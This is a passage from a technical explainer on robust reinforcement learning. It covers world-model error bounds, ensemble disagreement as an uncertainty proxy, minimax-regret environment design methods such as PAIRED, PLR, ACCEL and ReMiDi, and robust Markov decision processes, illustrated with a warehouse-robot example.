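The best of these bounds allows four times as much error as Rigter and colleagues' version, but still only about 1%. Lobel and Parr prove that no better limit on the value error exists under their assumptions. In their example, a policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, but the model gives it a small chance at each step of getting stuck in a state with no reward. With γ = 0.99 and a chance of 1%, the model values the policy at about 50 instead of 100. Small errors at every step can matter this much, though in most environments they will matter less.

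An error at a single step can also make the bound of Rigter and colleagues vacuous. With γ = 0.99, the first step has a weight of 1% in the average. If the model is certain and wrong about that step but perfect afterwards, the average error is 1%, four times the limit. The bound stays below 100 only if such a mistake comes after about step 137. In the two-door example, an error of ½ on the first step makes the average error 0.5% and the bound 198.

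Total variation is also a harsh measure for models like LeWorldModel, which predict a single point in the latent space. If the true next state differs even slightly from the prediction, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1, the same as for a wildly wrong prediction. Dann and colleagues suggest using distances that reflect the size of the error, such as the Wasserstein distance. A theorem with such a distance would have to assume a limit on how fast values change between nearby states, which reintroduces an assumption much like C.

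If an operator has no data from the new hall, e(θ) can reach 1, and every column of the table then exceeds 100. Low error in a thousand other halls doesn't change this, because the maximum over θ depends on the worst hall in the set. Data from the hall itself would help quickly in simple cases. If the model predicts every outcome with certainty and the outcomes are easy to recognise, about 1,200 independent transitions without a wrong prediction would show, with 95% confidence, that the average error is below 0.25%. Those transitions have to come from the situations that the exploration policy visits. Checking predictions of camera images is much harder.

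### Collecting data where the model seems worst

If developers can choose the training environments, the theorem gives them a reason to sample more often from those where the model's error is largest. WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness), an algorithm by Rigter and colleagues, does this. Computing the true error requires knowing the true dynamics, so WAKER estimates the error with an ensemble of ten neural networks. All ten predict the next latent state from the same latent state and action, but they start training from different random weights. WAKER measures their disagreement as the variance of their average predictions and uses it in place of total variation distance.

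Training repeats the following steps:

1. With probability 0.2, or if there are no estimates yet, WAKER draws an environment at random from the full range. Otherwise it draws one of the environments it has already visited, favouring those with high error estimates.
2. The exploration policy acts in that environment for an episode, and WAKER adds the recording to the training data.
3. The world model trains on all the recordings so far.
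4. WAKER takes real recordings from the data, encodes them as latent states, and runs the exploration policy from each state inside the model for 15 steps. The average disagreement along these imagined runs updates the error estimate for the environment that the recording came from.
5. The exploration policy trains on the same imagined runs, with disagreement as its reward.

The probabilities in step 1 come from a Boltzmann distribution over standardised estimates. In the main version, an environment whose estimate is one standard deviation above the mean is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose estimate equals the mean. Another version favours environments where the estimate is falling fastest.

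Every imagined run in step 4 starts from a real recording, so an environment that WAKER has never sampled has no error estimate, and the weighting can't select it. The random draws are meant to ensure that the algorithm eventually reaches every environment. This works in a simulator, where the developer can set up any environment on demand, but the operator can't draw the new hall at random before the robot has access to it. Rigter and colleagues want to replace the stored estimates with a function that predicts uncertainty across large sets of environments. Its estimate for an unvisited hall would be extrapolated from the halls already visited.

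The estimates also have no fixed scale. When the team trained one model on both a walking robot and a block-pushing task, they had to standardise the disagreement separately for each task because its size differed so much. A disagreement of 0.002 therefore can't be used in the theorem as an error of 0.2%. WAKER needs the estimates only to rank the environments.

### What the experiments measured

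The experiments, from 2023, use simulated robots that see only camera images. In Clean Up, a robot pushes up to four coloured blocks to goals in arenas of different sizes. In Terrain Walker and Terrain Hopper, legged robots move over randomly generated hills. The team trained each world model for six days without rewards, then trained policies for specific tasks inside the model. They tested each policy in 100 random environments and averaged its ten worst runs. All results are averages over five training seeds.

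One baseline draws environments uniformly at random throughout, and another trains only in the hardest environment. The score is the share of blocks in the right place for the block tasks and the total reward for the legged robots. Results for tests outside the training range are averages over all runs and tasks.

| Test | Uniform sampling | WAKER | Hardest environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, sorting (ten worst runs) | 0.397 | 0.711 | 0.240 |
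| Car Clean Up, sorting (ten worst runs) | 0.665 | 0.894 | 0.041 |
| Terrain Walker, walking (ten worst runs) | 749 | 818 | 543 |
| Terrain Hopper, standing (ten worst runs) | 662 | 640 | 507 |
| Clean Up, one block more than in training | 0.329 | 0.530 | 0.475 |
| Terrain Walker, steeper hills than in training | 603 | 660 | 665 |
| Terrain Hopper, stairs | 404 | 398 | 334 |

WAKER's advantage is large for the block tasks and smaller for the walker. In Clean Up it also raised the average over all 100 sorting runs, from 0.929 to 0.973, so most of the improvement was in the worst cases. The team had tuned one of WAKER's settings on this sorting task, which inflates the 0.711 somewhat, but WAKER also had a clear gain in Car Clean Up without separate tuning.

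The choice of actions mattered even more than the choice of environments. When the robot explored by acting at random, the score for the ten worst sorting runs was 0.007 with WAKER and 0.000 with uniform sampling. A robot that moves at random rarely pushes a block anywhere useful, so choosing better environments hardly helps.

In tests outside the training range, WAKER did much better than uniform sampling when an extra block was added, but slightly worse for the hopper on stairs. On steep hills, it did about as well as training only on the steepest hills available. These test environments closely resemble the training ones. The steep hills have a length scale 25% shorter than any in training, and the extra block looks like the others, so the results provide little evidence about performance in an unfamiliar building.

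Rigter and colleagues couldn't measure regret because they didn't know the best achievable performance in each environment, so these numbers give the value in the worst runs instead. A very hard arena lowers that value even for an excellent policy, whose regret there may be close to zero. The results show that WAKER raises low scores, which is the aim of maximin, but they don't show how much it lowers maximum regret. When the task's reward is known, developers can also choose training environments by estimated regret.

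### When an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Disagreement among models is only a proxy for their error. When ten models make different predictions, most of them must be wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because all ten may share the same mistake, as can happen when they are trained on the log of the driver with the radio.

Members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that measuring the members' disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. If the members converge on similar solutions, they disagree little even where they are all inaccurate. WAKER's ten networks also share one encoder. If that encoder maps an unfamiliar maze to a familiar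 one, all ten receive the same misleading latent state and can make the same wrong predictions about the walls.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a more general theoretical argument against treating disagreement as a measure of ignorance. In a linear model, the data may leave some weights undetermined, and each ensemble member keeps its initial values for those weights throughout training. Doubling the spread of the initial weights then quadruples the variance between members, although the data are the same. If the training objective instead has a unique solution, every member reaches it and the disagreement vanishes, however few data there are. Real networks lie between these cases, so a developer can't convert disagreement into a probability of error without checking it against real outcomes.

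*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) carries out such a check on the follow-up to a published robot world model. The members of the released ensemble share part of their network. Training them independently made the ensemble about half as overconfident, but over 100-step predictions its typical errors were still 5.2 times its stated uncertainty. Intervals that should have contained the true outcome about 68% of the time did so 15% of the time. A correction factor for each prediction length worked better on the released model, but on a model that had never seen the test episodes, it brought only 17 of 36 estimates into the acceptable range.

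For WAKER, the order of the errors matters more than their size. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement ranked one world model's errors well near the training data and poorly further away. Adding a measure of distance from the training data to correct this made the ranking worse in new environments, where plain disagreement stayed informative. Disagreement can therefore still be useful outside the training data, but its reliability varies, and nobody can determine how reliable it is in a new environment without data from that environment.

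Low error on rewards isn't a safe substitute either. Vakalis compared five sizes of a published world model on a simulated running task. The largest predicted rewards almost as well as any, but it was the worst at predicting quantities such as the robot's speed, and its planning performance collapsed. In another test, three copies of LeWorldModel represented the robot's current speed correctly, but their predictions of how an action would change it over five steps were worse than predicting no change. Their predicted change in the latent state was close to correct overall, so checking only the overall latent prediction would have missed the failure. Five copies of a different model did not fail as badly.

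The hidden state of a recurrent world model may contain another warning signal. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) could read from it how often the model's recent predictions had been wrong. In a test that held current prediction error fixed, this signal identified confusion moderately well, while an ensemble did worse than chance. However, the test gave a clean result on only one of three tasks. The signal depends on comparing predictions with observations, so it too would start to help only after the robot started moving around the hall.

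Agreement among ten models also gives little information about how many other models would have fitted the data. Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard is it to Confuse a World Model?*, search for such alternatives. Given a learned model, its best policy and a worse policy, they adjust the model until the worse policy performs better, while keeping its predictions along the best policy's path as close as possible to the original ones. In a small U-shaped maze, the altered model had a gap in one wall and was otherwise almost unchanged. An agent following the original best policy would rarely go near that wall, so its observations would barely distinguish the two models.

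The search took 165 iterations for a poorly trained model and 1,506 for the best-trained one. Radji and Maillard take a longer search as a sign that a decision can depend more on the model. This test is more relevant than general disagreement because it looks only for errors that would change the decision. However, the evidence comes from one maze, and a search that finds no alternative may have missed one. The distance is also measured from the learned model, so an alternative can still be hard to find when that model assigns high probability to wrong predictions.

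### Does low regret require a model?

A model's errors are hard to limit, and an agent with low regret across enough different problems can't avoid this difficulty by doing without an explicit world model. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that an observer could reconstruct a model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone.

The theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment. For example, suppose an agent can drive slowly, which is worth 0.6, or fast, which is worth 1 if the aisles are clear and 0 if they aren't. The aisles are naturally clear with an unknown probability p. The operator announces that a crew will clear them with probability q and otherwise leave them alone, so fast driving is worth q + (1−q)p. Suppose the agent has zero regret and always drives slowly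 when q is below 0.2 and fast when q is above 0.2. The two options must be equally good at q = 0.2, so 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.6, and p is 0.5. We can therefore work out p from the agent's choices, whether or not any part of its network represents p explicitly.

An agent whose regret may be as high as 0.02 can switch anywhere between q = 0.16 and q = 0.24, so the observer knows p only to within about 0.03. Richens and Everitt generalize this result. They prove that, for nearly all problems of a certain kind, an observer can use an agent's policies under a large set of interventions to recover an approximate causal model of everything that affects the reward. When the regret is small, the model's error shrinks in proportion to it. They also prove the reverse, that an accurate enough causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such interventions.

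This holds only if the best policy depends on the environment. If slow driving were best in every hall, an agent could have zero regret everywhere without knowing anything about the halls. The theorem also does not apply to problems in which the agent's action changes the environment, which include most of robotics. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decisions in 2025.

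Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. To find out how often the wheels slip, an observer could offer it a choice between two goals, such as slipping at most 30 times in 100 attempts to brake or slipping more than 30 times. The agent's choice shows which it treats as more likely, and moving the threshold locates the probability. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the reconstructed probability is at most

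√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If the wheels slip 30% of the time and δ is 0.1, goals of up to 101 steps determine the probability of slipping to within about 7 percentage points, and goals of up to 1,001 steps to within about 2. But for a rare event, such as a collision with a probability of 1%, the possible error with 101 steps is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore achieve this level of performance while treating the collision as impossible.

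Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs no world model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they also tested agents that failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. The reconstructed transition probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, so low average regret may be enough to recover them in practice.

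The proof requires an environment that the agent observes fully and in which it can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply to the two doors. It also shows only that an observer could extract a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Adapting to a new environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because the agent has to know which variables cause which. The warehouse robot's problem is harder still in one respect, because both theorems assume that somebody tells the agent which goal or change it faces, but nobody describes the new hall to the robot.

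The same reasoning explains why no policy trained on Yu's recordings can have low regret in both possible environments. The choices of such a policy would have to reveal the outcome of action 1, which the recordings don't contain. Training a policy without an explicit world model doesn't supply that outcome. Richens and colleagues conclude that when an accurate model can't be obtained, an agent with long-term goals will have to learn some of the environment while acting in it.

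## Estimating regret when the best policy is unknown

Developers who have a simulator and know the task's reward can estimate a policy's value in any simulated hall by running it there repeatedly and averaging the results. To calculate regret, they also need the value of the best policy for that hall, which they can't learn by running the robot's own policy. Suppose the robot reaches its goal in 60% of runs in one hall, and each arrival counts as 1 and each failure as 0. If a better policy would always arrive, the robot's regret is 0.4. If forklifts block the only aisle in the other 40% of runs, no policy could do better, so its regret is 0.

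Even with a perfect simulator, developers may be unable to calculate regret, because it depends on the value of the best policy. A program can simulate chess exactly from its rules, but nobody knows the value of best play from the opening position. In a small maze, a shortest-path algorithm finds the best route, so developers can calculate regret. In larger problems, they usually know only that the best value is at least as high as that of any policy they have tried. This gives a lower bound on regret, but a worst-case guarantee needs an upper bound.

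### A game between a teacher and a student

In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues turned minimax regret into a training method, which they called unsupervised environment design. A teacher, usually another algorithm, picks environments (called levels) from the set Θ, and a student learns to act in them. The teacher chooses levels to maximize the student's regret, which the student tries to minimize.

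At a Nash equilibrium of this game, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the earlier table with two policies, choosing bold with probability ¾ and safe otherwise gave an expected regret of 1.5 in both environments, so the teacher can't raise it by choosing environments differently. If the teacher picks environment 1 with probability ¼, safe and bold both have an expected regret of 1.5, so the student can't lower it either.

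The same reasoning shows why the student's policy at equilibrium is always a minimax-regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a lower maximum regret. Let v be the expected regret at equilibrium. The teacher can't raise v by choosing different levels, so the student's regret is at most v in every level. Since the student can't lower v by switching policies, every other policy has an expected regret of at least v under the teacher's probabilities, and therefore a regret of at least v in some level.

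Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, note that an equilibrium exists whenever the game is finite, but that training is not guaranteed to reach it. The result covers only the levels available to the teacher and assumes the teacher has access to the true regret.

A student with low maximum regret can still fail at its task. According to Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, the equilibrium student can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions. For example, suppose that reaching the exit of a maze earns a reward between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. A policy that solves every solvable maze has a regret of at most 0.4, while one that always fails in some solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.6 there.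 The minimax-regret policy therefore succeeds at least some of the time in every solvable maze. If a slow success earned only 0.3, this argument wouldn't hold, because the regret could be 0.7 for succeeding slowly and as little as 0.3 for failing. The argument also requires that a single policy can solve all the solvable mazes.

A teacher does better to maximise the student's regret than to minimise its value. A teacher that minimises value, as in maximin, tends to pick impossible mazes, where the student learns nothing and has zero regret. The usual comparison is domain randomisation, which picks levels at random.

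### Four substitutes for the best value

PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced, trains a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the student and estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the student's. The antagonist can't do better than the best policy, so on average this estimate is never too high, but it can be much too low. If the best policy scores 10, the antagonist 7 and the student 6, the estimate is 1 but the true regret is 4. If both agents fail a level, the estimate is zero even if a better policy would solve it.

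Measuring regret against a known policy is still useful for finding faults. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MADRID, a method that searches a football video game for situations where a trained agent does worse than a reference policy. Each one shows that a better policy exists, but finding none shows only that the reference policies weren't better.

PAIRED's teacher is a learning agent that builds each level from scratch, and Mead and colleagues report that such teachers struggle to keep their levels varied. Most later methods use Prioritised Level Replay (PLR), which generates levels at random, scores them, and keeps the high-scoring ones for further training. ACCEL extends PLR by also making small random changes to high-scoring levels. These methods have no antagonist, so they calculate the score from the student's own runs.

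One such score, positive value loss, uses the student's value network, which predicts the student's future reward from what it observes. At each step t, the surprise is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

where rₜ is the reward and V(oₜ) is the network's prediction from the observation oₜ. A positive surprise means that things went better than predicted. The score is the average over all steps of

max(0, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …)

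where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. Mead and colleagues remark that this seems a poor match for regret, because it is high where the student does better than expected. It remains in use, for instance as the regret signal in Liu and Chen's *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Maximum Monte Carlo replaces the unknown best value with R_max, the highest return the student has ever achieved in the level. The score is the average of R_max − V(oₜ) over all steps. This score is close to regret once the student has had at least one near-perfect run. It works only when the reward comes at the end of an episode, because R_max includes reward from the whole episode, while V(oₜ) estimates only the reward still to come.

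Learnability drops the attempt to estimate regret. If the student succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score is

p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = ½ and zero for levels that the student always or never solves. In a solvable level where success is worth 1, regret is 1 − p if the best policy always succeeds, so learnability is regret multiplied by the student's success rate.

The following example compares these scores, without discounting and with λ = 1, in three mazes where reaching the exit gives a reward of 1. The student never succeeds in maze A, although the best policy always does. In maze B the student succeeds 90% of the time, and its value network predicts 0.7 throughout. Maze C has no way out. The network predicts 0 in A and C.

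| | Maze A (hard) | Maze B (nearly mastered) | Maze C (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

All three scores rank B above A, although A's regret is ten times as high. The value network's error in B makes the first two scores too large there, but correcting it wouldn't change the ranking. If the student's failed runs look the same in A and C, any score based only on those runs is the same for both mazes. The true regret is 1 in A and 0 in C, so the score is off by at least ½ in one of them. PAIRED can do better, but only if the antagonist solves maze A.

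A low score in A may be sensible for training, because a student that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from, and an easier maze may teach it more. But a guarantee about the worst maze has to cover A, so someone who wants that guarantee needs A to score high.

### How well the scores track regret

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the usual scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot with a laser range finder drives to a goal. They ran their best student trained by PLR with Maximum Monte Carlo on random levels and selected 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the student on the selected levels again, with ten parallel runs of 512 steps, and compared the average scores with its success rate.

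Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. A teacher using either score therefore spends much of training on levels the student can already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes the problem, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't predict its chances of success well.

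The paper concludes that the scores track success rate instead of regret. It compared the scores with success rate and learnability, not with regret directly. But in solvable levels of this kind, regret is close to one minus the success rate, so a score that rises with success falls with regret. The correlations come from one student in one simulation.

A further experiment tests the objective separately from its estimates. In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues could check whether a level was solvable, so they trained a student on the solvable levels with the highest values of 1 − p, which is nearly the true regret. This student did about as well as the best of the others, both on its worst levels and on a set of hand-designed ones. When the team used the same score without removing unsolvable levels, the student did poorly, because an unsolvable level always scores 1. Minimax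 regret can thus be a good training objective if someone supplies information about which levels are solvable.

Only their own method, Sampling for Learnability, matched that student. By default, it draws 5,000 random levels, runs the student on each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the student for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random levels before drawing again. To test robustness, they generated 10,000 solvable levels, ran each student ten times on every level, and selected the levels where it did worst. They then reran the student on those levels and reported only the new results, so that bad luck in the first runs didn't affect the score. The methods performed about equally on average over all 10,000 levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better than domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels.

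Learnability applies only to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, success or failure, and estimating p takes many runs. It also gives maze A a score of zero, so the agent trains on such a maze only after practice elsewhere has led to a first success in it.

### An estimate from wasted opportunities

Mead and colleagues propose a score that detects when the student was in a good position and then lost it. Suppose the student's true value at the start of a maze is 0.5. After its first turn the value is 0.8, after the second it is 0.3, and then the student gets stuck and receives 0. If the maze is deterministic, another policy could copy the first turn and then continue as the student usually does, for a value of 0.8. The best policy is worth at least that much, so the student's regret is at least 0.3. Positive value loss is zero for this run with λ = 1, because the result from each step onwards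 was worse than predicted.

In general, for a deterministic environment, the limit is

regret ≥ max over n of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) ] − V(s₀)

where V(sₙ) is the student's true value in the state it reaches after n steps, and n = 0 gives V(s₀) itself. The score that Mead and colleagues use, Maximised Negative Advantage, subtracts what the run went on to achieve instead of V(s₀), which would be 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 for the whole run above. This is noisier but relies less on the network's prediction at the start. They average the result over different numbers of steps and over all starting points along the run.

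The inequality holds only for true values, but the student has only a learned network's estimates of them. If the network is too optimistic about an impossible maze, the estimated regret is positive even though no policy could do better. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level that the student has never solved. This rule removes maze C, but it also removes maze A.

The experiments use Minigrid, a simulation of small grid mazes, and average eight training runs for each method. In ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, the new score improved both PLR and ACCEL compared with the older scores. The improvement was larger in mazes with a key and a locked door. Only a few random mazes require the key, because the student can walk around the door in most of them. On test mazes that required the key, PLR with either older score did extremely badly, while PLR with the new score was the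 best of the replay methods. Sampling for Learnability also did poorly on these mazes.

Mead and colleagues then used the score to train a teacher that builds each maze while the student explores it. The teacher gets feedback on each part as the student sees it, whereas earlier teachers got one score for a whole maze. This teacher did best in the mazes with keys, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 cells. Training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL. These results measure how often students solve the test mazes, so they show that the score picks useful levels. A guarantee would require knowing how far the score is from the true regret, which these results don't measure.

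### When some regret can't be removed

Accurate estimates would reveal a different problem, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation. In their example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal on the left or the right, and the student can't see which. It gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where it gets 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing.

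As with the two doors, the student can do no better in the T-mazes than toss a coin. Its expected value is then 0, compared with 1 for a policy that always chooses correctly, so its regret is 1. Regret in an ordinary maze can't exceed 0.9. A student that tosses a coin in the T-mazes therefore has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze perfectly or stands still in all of them, and both policies are minimax-regret policies. The teacher can always get a regret of 1 from a T-maze, so it gains nothing by showing the student an ordinary maze, and the student stops improving while it still has a lot to learn.

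An operator's list of possible halls can have the same effect. If it includes two halls that the robot can't tell apart until a mistake is irreversible, the regret from that pair may exceed any regret possible in the other halls. Under minimax regret, the robot then only has to keep its regret in the other halls below that level.

Beukman and colleagues solve the game in rounds. The first round finds an ordinary minimax-regret policy. They then fix what this policy does after every history that can occur in the levels the teacher used, remove those levels, and solve the game again for the rest. They repeat this until no levels remain. In the example, the first round fixes the student's coin toss in the T-mazes. Ordinary mazes look different from the start, so the second round can still set the student's behaviour in them and reduce its regret there to 0. Beukman and colleagues prove that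 neither the maximum regret over all levels nor the maximum over the remaining levels rises from one round to the next.

Because its behaviour is fixed, the student also has to toss its coin in an ordinary maze that begins with the same picture as a T-maze, even when another action would be much better there. The method therefore doesn't always find the lowest possible regret in the second-worst levels.

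A game with 64 levers illustrates the difference. One lever is worth 1 and the others −1. The student can see which lever is right in some levels but not in others, where the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing at random in a hidden level has an expected value of about −9.7, compared with 10 for a policy that knows the answer, so the regret is about 19.7. Regret in a visible level is at most 2. Beukman and colleagues trained one student with PLR, using the exact regret as the score, and another with their refined method, ReMiDi. Both found the right hidden lever about once in 64 attempts. When the answer was visible, the ReMiDi student always chose correctly, while the PLR student, which had almost never practised on such levels, failed.

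They found the same pattern in simulated robots that had to either walk or guess an arbitrary action. After training, a two-legged walker scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with PLR, and a simulated cheetah scored 321 with ReMiDi and −19 with PLR. The team designed all these experiments to produce stagnation, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that current scores are inaccurate, so the teacher doesn't find the levels with irreducible regret reliably enough to get stuck on them. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur in which levels, and its guarantees hold only at equilibrium.

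### Benchmarks that the model invents or hides

So far, the teacher's simulator has been correct and only the best policy has been unknown. In a learned world model, the model's best policy may depend on something that doesn't exist in the real environment.

Suppose that in the crowded hall from the earlier example, driving slowly is the best achievable policy, with a value of 4, and driving fast is worth 2. The loading yard is locked, but the world model shows it as open and values the detour at 11. The regret calculated from the model is then 9 instead of 2 for driving fast, and 7 instead of 0 for driving slowly. The unavailable detour can switch the minimax-regret choice from bold to safe, just as adding a real option did.

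The error can also make regret look smaller than it is. If the yard is open but the model shows it as locked, the best value in the model is 4 instead of the true 11. Driving fast then appears to have a regret of 2 when its true regret is 9. Because the model omits the better route, an operator who relied on this calculation would believe that the maximum regret was small.

Writing V̂ for values in the model, π̂ for the model's best policy and π* for the truly best one, the error in the estimated regret of a policy π is

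[ V̂(π̂) − V(π*) ] − [ V̂(π) − V(π) ]

The second bracket is the model's error about the robot's own policy, and it can cancel part of the first only by luck. The first tends to be positive even when the model has no bias, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, as in the earlier example with 1,000 halls. If 100 policies are all worth 4 and the model's errors are again independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2.8, the highest estimate will be about 11. A policy that the model values correctly then appears to have a regret of about 7 instead of 0.

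A teacher that looks for high regret inside the model makes this worse, because it also searches over environments and will tend to pick those where the model predicts the most attractive opportunities that don't exist. Ignoring levels that the student has never solved gives less protection, since a student in a faulty model can solve an impossible maze by walking through a wall. Maximin doesn't use the best achievable value, so a false opportunity affects it only if the planner is considering a policy that relies on it. It still depends on the model's values for the policies it compares.

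Keeping the real simulator is one way to avoid invented opportunities, but the operator has no simulator for the new hall. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write new levels as code, which the engine of the game Craftax runs. They chose the engine over a learned world model so that every level would follow valid rules, and they score levels by learnability because exact regret is intractable. The student's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative.

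### Training inside a frozen model

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a student entirely inside a learned model. For each of seven video games in the Procgen collection, they recorded a million transitions in 200 levels, using expert, mediocre and random players. They trained a video world model on these recordings, froze it, and had the student practise in it. They then tested the student in levels of the real game that had supplied no data.

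A "level" in this method is a starting frame from the recordings and a number of steps to imagine, between 5 and 22. Half the time the algorithm picks a new combination at random; otherwise it replays an earlier one with a high score. The score is a version of positive value loss that counts only positive surprises. The table shows average returns in the test levels over three training runs. The first column gives the best of six methods that learned directly from the recordings.

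| Game | No world model | World model, random levels | World model, scored levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Training in the world model on random levels did about as well as the best method without a world model. Choosing levels by score raised the return by 16% to 41%, so the choice of levels accounts for most of the gain. This is good evidence that an inaccurate proxy can improve training even when it measures only what a model has generated.

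The experiment doesn't show that the score measures regret, because Güzel and colleagues report no comparison between imagined scores and true regret. A positive surprise can come from the model's mistakes as well as the student's inexperience. In CoinRun, the algorithm selected longer imagined runs more often late in training. Güzel and colleagues take this as a sign that the student was ready for harder tasks, but the model's errors also have more time to accumulate in longer runs. Every run began from a real frame and lasted at most 22 steps, which limited how much error could build up. The test levels also came from the same generator as the 200 recorded ones, so they were much closer to the training data than an unfamiliar building would be.

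### Regret as prediction error

Researchers use "regret" for several quantities. In the theory behind UCRL2, it is the total reward an agent loses while it learns, so it usually grows with time. In environment design, it is the shortfall of one policy in one level, or a proxy for that shortfall. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) use "latent regret" in *PROWL* for the prediction error of a world model. They run a policy in the real game, have the model predict the same stretch of play from the same actions, and measure the distance between the predicted and real latent states.

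A world model's prediction error is calculated without using reward or the best policy. A large error, such as failing to predict the static on a television, may not reduce the player's reward at all, while a tiny one, such as showing a locked door as open, may reduce it a lot. Prediction error also does not quite measure how far the model falls short of the best possible model, because even that model makes errors in a random environment.

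PROWL trains a policy, the adversary, to find actions in Minecraft whose outcomes the world model predicts badly. The model has about 1.3 billion parameters. The adversary starts as a copy of a policy that imitates human players, and it is penalized for departing from that policy's behaviour. The team adds the worst-predicted recordings to the training data, updates the model, and repeats the process. PROWL measures error directly by comparing the model's predictions with what happened in the game, whereas WAKER, by Rigter and colleagues, estimates error from disagreement among networks.

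The team tested the result on 300 recordings of people doing three tasks absent from the original training data. They compared PROWL with the original model and with a model given the same amount of extra training on recordings of the human-like policy. The second measure in the table is the error in predicted motion between frames. Lower numbers are better.

| Model | Latent error, all clips | Latent error, hardest 10% | Motion error, all clips | Motion error, hardest 10% |
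|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.651 | 0.989 | 28.2 | 37.1 |
| Extra training, human-like play | 0.645 | 0.917 | 25.6 | 31.6 |
| PROWL | 0.629 | 0.903 | 24.6 | 29.4 |

Averaged over all clips, PROWL's latent error is 3.5% lower than the original model's and 2.5% lower than that of the model given ordinary extra training. On the hardest clips, ordinary extra training achieved more than four fifths of the reduction in latent error. The adversary improved motion prediction more than latent error, by 3.9% over all clips and 6.9% on the hardest. The team trained each of its six configurations only once and reported different ones on different tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

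The size of the penalty was critical. With a weak penalty, the adversary learned to spin the camera, and late in training it turned the view about twice as fast as adversaries with stronger penalties did. Rapid rotation is hard to predict, so it earned a high score, but training on it led to visual artefacts instead of better predictions of the game. Across all configurations, the adversaries found 27 action combinations that appeared in neither the human recordings nor ordinary extra play, but the camera-spinning adversary found none of them. Güzel and colleagues conclude that prediction error alone isn't a sufficient training signal.

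In the operator's case, the penalty would have to keep the adversary's driving close to that of a real warehouse robot. The adversary would also need to drive in the new hall, because PROWL calculates its score by comparing each prediction with what the robot's camera then records.

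## Planning against the worst model in a set

Unlike minimax regret, maximin needs only a set of environments and the value of the planner's own policy in each. Robust Markov decision processes apply this calculation to problems with many steps. Garud Iyengar published the basic theory in 2005, as did Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) is a book-length introduction to the field that grew from their work.

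### The robust Bellman equation

An ordinary Markov decision process gives one probability distribution over next states for each state s and action a. A robust one gives a set of distributions P(s, a), any of which might be the true one. The planner then assumes the worst:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

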